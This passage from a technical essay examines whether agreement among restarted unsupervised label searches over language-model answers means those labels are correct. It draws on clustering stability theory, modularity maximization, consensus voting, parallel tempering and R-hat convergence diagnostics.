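| Log-likelihood of the other solutions, compared with the usual one | about 9,600 nats lower | 33 to 114 nats higher |
| Accuracy of the other solutions | as low as 8.5% | about 8–9% |

With eight sampled answers, the three bad runs had a far lower likelihood, so restarting the search and keeping the run with the highest likelihood on each split would have discarded them.

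With one answer per model, the bad solution had the higher likelihood on every split. It gave the strongest models very low reliabilities and treated each answer they gave as evidence against that answer. Its accuracy was well below chance for four-option questions, so it was using real information backwards, much like the reversed labeling in the harmlessness example.

In this setting, 56 of the 200 random starts (28%) reached the bad solution. At that rate, at least one of ten random starts would reach it 96% of the time, and choosing the run with the highest likelihood would then cut accuracy from about 72% to about 8%. Rozza and colleagues avoided this by using a single run started from 0.6. They acknowledge that the result they report for this setting is not the best solution by their own objective.

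In another analysis from the same paper, agreement between starts was misleading. Rozza and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 84 groups of three models, using sampled answers but giving each model's eight samples the combined weight of one. In 58 of the groups, the method collapsed to an average accuracy of 15.8%. It reached the same solution from each of three starting points, so a test based only on restarts would have classified that solution as stable.

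A different check, which doesn't require correct answers, would have caught most of these failures. It measures how often a solution matches the most common answer. On one split, the collapsed solutions matched it on 17% of the test questions, compared with 67% for the others. Flagging every solution that matched on less than 40% of questions would have caught 54 of the 58 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26 groups.

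For a label search, one could compare the final labels with the model's zero-shot answers. If the zero-shot answers are 60% accurate and the labels are 90% accurate, with independent mistakes, the two should agree on about 58% of the examples. The reversed labels would agree on 42%. That difference is easy to see with 1,000 examples but uncertain with 128. The check would miss labels that follow another concept the model already favors, and it could penalize a search that corrects a widespread mistake in the zero-shot answers.

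### Why a unique optimum gives stable results

Research on clustering explains why results can agree without being correct. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabeled data into groups, usually by minimizing a measure of how badly the groups fit the data. People often choose the number of groups by testing which number gives the most stable results.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) analyzed this practice in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They measured how much the clusterings of two random samples from the same source differ as the samples grow. If the objective has a unique best clustering and the algorithm finds nearly optimal ones, the difference shrinks to zero, because two clusterings close to the same optimum must be close to each other. This holds whether or not the optimum is correct.

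They also proved that certain symmetries make the results unstable. In one of their examples, the data is spread evenly over two separate intervals of equal length, and an algorithm must form three groups. It has to split one of the intervals, and both choices are equally good, so the answer varies with the sample. If one interval holds slightly more of the data, splitting that interval becomes the unique optimum and the result becomes stable, even though three is still the wrong number of groups. An algorithm that always puts everything in one group is also stable.

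If the objective scores the party labeling even slightly higher than the truth labeling, a perfect search could return party every time. The result would be stable because the optimum is unique, however small its lead.

This theory assumes that the algorithm always finds the best solution. Von Luxburg's review also covers k-means as people run it in practice, where it starts from random points and can stop at a local optimum. Stability is more informative in this setting. If the data come from two well-separated clusters, and a good starting procedure places a center in each, k-means with two groups nearly always finds them. With three groups, it splits one cluster or the other, each about half the time. Von Luxburg is therefore cautiously optimistic about using stability to detect when there are too many groups.

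A label search more often has too few labels than too many. If politicians' statements vary by both truth and party, they form four natural clusters, such as true statements by one party and false ones by the other. Two labels can divide these by truth or by party. von Luxburg introduces instability with almost the same picture, in which two groups can split four clusters horizontally or vertically. For k-means with too few groups, the review finds that small differences in the data can decide whether the results are stable. In one example with three clusters, the algorithm nearly always merged the same two when all three were the same size, but which two it merged varied when one was larger. Changing the share of statements from each party would test whether a label search is sensitive in this way.

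### Thousands of nearly equal solutions

So far the runs have fallen into a few groups, but in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) studied a problem with an enormous number of good solutions. The task is to divide a network into communities, and the score, called modularity, compares the number of links inside the communities with the number expected by chance.

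In a network of 20 similar communities, merging two of them lowers the score by at most 0.005, out of a maximum of 1. If the communities form a chain, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to choose which neighbors to merge. With so many alternatives, a high score is easy to reach but the best solution is hard to find. Good and colleagues argue that this is why many search methods find high scores yet return different communities.

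One study used simulated annealing from random starts to sample ways of dividing real metabolic networks, which link the chemicals that react with one another in a cell, into communities. For the bacterium that causes syphilis, the high-scoring divisions disagreed substantially. Almost half of the average difference between them came from the two largest communities, so they differed in major structure as well as in details.

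A dataset of statements could have a similar structure if it covers many topics and the labels on one topic do little to predict the labels on another. With ten topics and two plausible concepts for each, there are 1,024 combinations, and many could have similar scores. Bootstrapping produced one such combination when it labeled math by correctness and political opinions by leaning. If the concept for each topic were selected independently in two runs, and the two concepts gave the same label to half of the examples, the runs would agree on 75% of the labels on average. The full agreement table might show no clear groups, but comparing the runs topic by topic would show two groups within each topic.

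To test how far language models treat topics separately, one could label a few examples on one topic by truth or by party and measure how much the predictions on another topic change. If the effect is strong, labelings that mix truth and party would score badly, and there would be fewer of them to find.

Good and colleagues also show that repeated runs of one method can understate the variety of solutions. On the same network, the Louvain method, a fast way to find communities, gave a much narrower range of results than simulated annealing, with a standard deviation of 0.095 rather than 0.223 in the average density of links within a community. A deterministic method returns the same answer every time, so repeating it reveals no variety at all. Even within simulated annealing, the kinds of change the search could propose affected which optima it found. ICM proposes only the model's most probable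 label, so agreement between ICM runs would be stronger evidence of stability if Gibbs updates from the same starts reached the same labels.

### Combining the runs

With many runs, one can combine the labelings instead of choosing one. The simplest way is to align the label names across runs and give each example its majority label. This needs no further use of the model, and the size of the majority shows which labels are uncertain. A label that 19 of 20 runs agree on is stable, but one might leave out an example on which the runs split 11 to 9.

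Without alignment, a labeling and its reversal would cancel out. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes a method that avoids this problem by recording in a table how often the runs put each pair of items in the same group, clustering the items using that table, and repeating until the results agree. The review cautions that some items may have no clear consensus when several good divisions exist.

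A majority vote across runs tends to fail when most runs reach the wrong concept, while choosing the highest score tends to fail when a wrong concept scores higher than the right one. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of reaching the right concept and otherwise reaches a single rival. With eleven runs, the majority is right only 8% of the time. Choosing the highest score is right 98% of the time if the right concept scores higher than the rival. If the rival scores higher, this method fails whenever at least one run finds the rival. If each run instead has a 70% chance of reaching the right concept, the majority is right 92% of the time, whichever concept scores higher.

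Voting can also create a labeling that no run proposed. If a third of the runs label by truth, a third by party and a third by caution, the majority marks a statement True when at least two of the three labelings do. This new labeling can look stable because repeating the whole procedure would give much the same result, and it would still satisfy a rule that exactly one statement in each mirrored pair is True. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012) reports that consensus divisions are more stable than the best individual ones. Consensus is useful when the runs vary slightly around one concept, but it can hide disagreement when they find different concepts. It is better to group the runs first and vote only within each group.

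Combining different methods may help more than repeating one. *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks* (2024) found that a consensus of several algorithms was more accurate than a consensus of Louvain runs alone, and recommended removing outliers first. With labels, the benefit would be smaller if the methods shared a base model.

### Moving between basins

How often restarts reach a labeling depends on the search as well as the objective. *Parallel tempering* can show how much probability the objective alone gives each labeling. It runs several Gibbs samplers at different temperatures and occasionally swaps their labelings. The hot samplers move easily between basins, and the cold ones spend more time at the best labelings.

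If β is the inverse temperature and P is the probability the model gives to a labeling, the method accepts a swap with probability

min(1, (P of the hot sampler's labeling / P of the cold sampler's labeling)^(β cold − β hot))

In the example with burgers and fries, a single sampler took about four billion updates to leave the mayo pair at β = 4, but only 151 at β = 1. Suppose the two samplers run side by side, and the hot one (β = 1) has reached mustard and ketchup while the cold one (β = 4) is still at mayo. These pairs have probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.30, respectively, so the method accepts a swap of the samplers' states about one time in five. The cold sampler can then change basins within thousands of updates instead of billions.

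A real dataset would need more temperatures, because the probabilities of two labelings with hundreds of labels can differ enormously, and the method would reject almost every swap between distant temperatures. The number of samplers typically has to grow with about the square root of the number of labels. Each sampler takes as much compute as an ordinary Gibbs run, plus the scoring for each swap. With coherence, scoring takes one pass over the prompt per labeling.

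Tempering needs a fixed objective over complete labelings, so it would not work with ICM's growing set. With a fixed objective, it could show, for example, that a labeling reached by 80% of ordinary runs has only 10% of the probability, which would be good evidence of a shortcoming in the search. If the objective gave most of the probability to the wrong concept, tempering would not help, because it would find that concept more reliably.

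### Checking whether samplers have converged

Statisticians who use Gibbs sampling have a standard way to compare runs, called R-hat. One picks a number that can be computed from each labeling and tracks it through several long runs. Let W be the average variance of that number within a run, and V an estimate of its variance over all runs together. Then

R-hat = √(V / W)

If every run covers the same range of labelings, V and W are about equal and R-hat is close to 1. If the runs have settled in different places, V is larger than W. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends using at least four runs from widely different starts and accepting the results only if an improved, rank-based version of R-hat is below 1.01. The traditional version can miss serious problems, such as one run that varies much less than the others.

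For labels, R-hat depends heavily on which number is compared across runs. Suppose two of four runs label statements by truth and two by party, in a dataset where half the statements are true and half come from each party. The share of True labels is about 50% in all four runs, so its R-hat would be close to 1. Agreement with the party labels works much better. If it averages 95% in two runs and 50% in the others, with a standard deviation of 3 points within each run, the traditional R-hat is about 8.7. When no labels exist for a rival concept, one can instead use agreement with the final labeling of an earlier run.

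Computing R-hat takes little compute beyond the runs themselves, but the runs must be long and their labels must keep changing. If a search cools until its labels freeze, the within-run variance W is zero, and R-hat is undefined because its formula divides by W. For ICM and other searches that stop at one labeling, comparing the final labels is the appropriate test.

Vehtari and colleagues also estimate an effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. When runs are stuck in separate basins, this estimate falls to about the number of basins found. Four runs of 1,000 rounds that have settled on two concepts would count as roughly two observations, whereas one run examined alone could appear to provide hundreds.

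R-hat can't detect a basin that none of the runs has visited. If every run starts from labels close to truth, R-hat may be 1 even though a search started from party labels would never leave them. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version that checks convergence across a quantity's whole range and catches some failures that other versions miss. The paper still calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".
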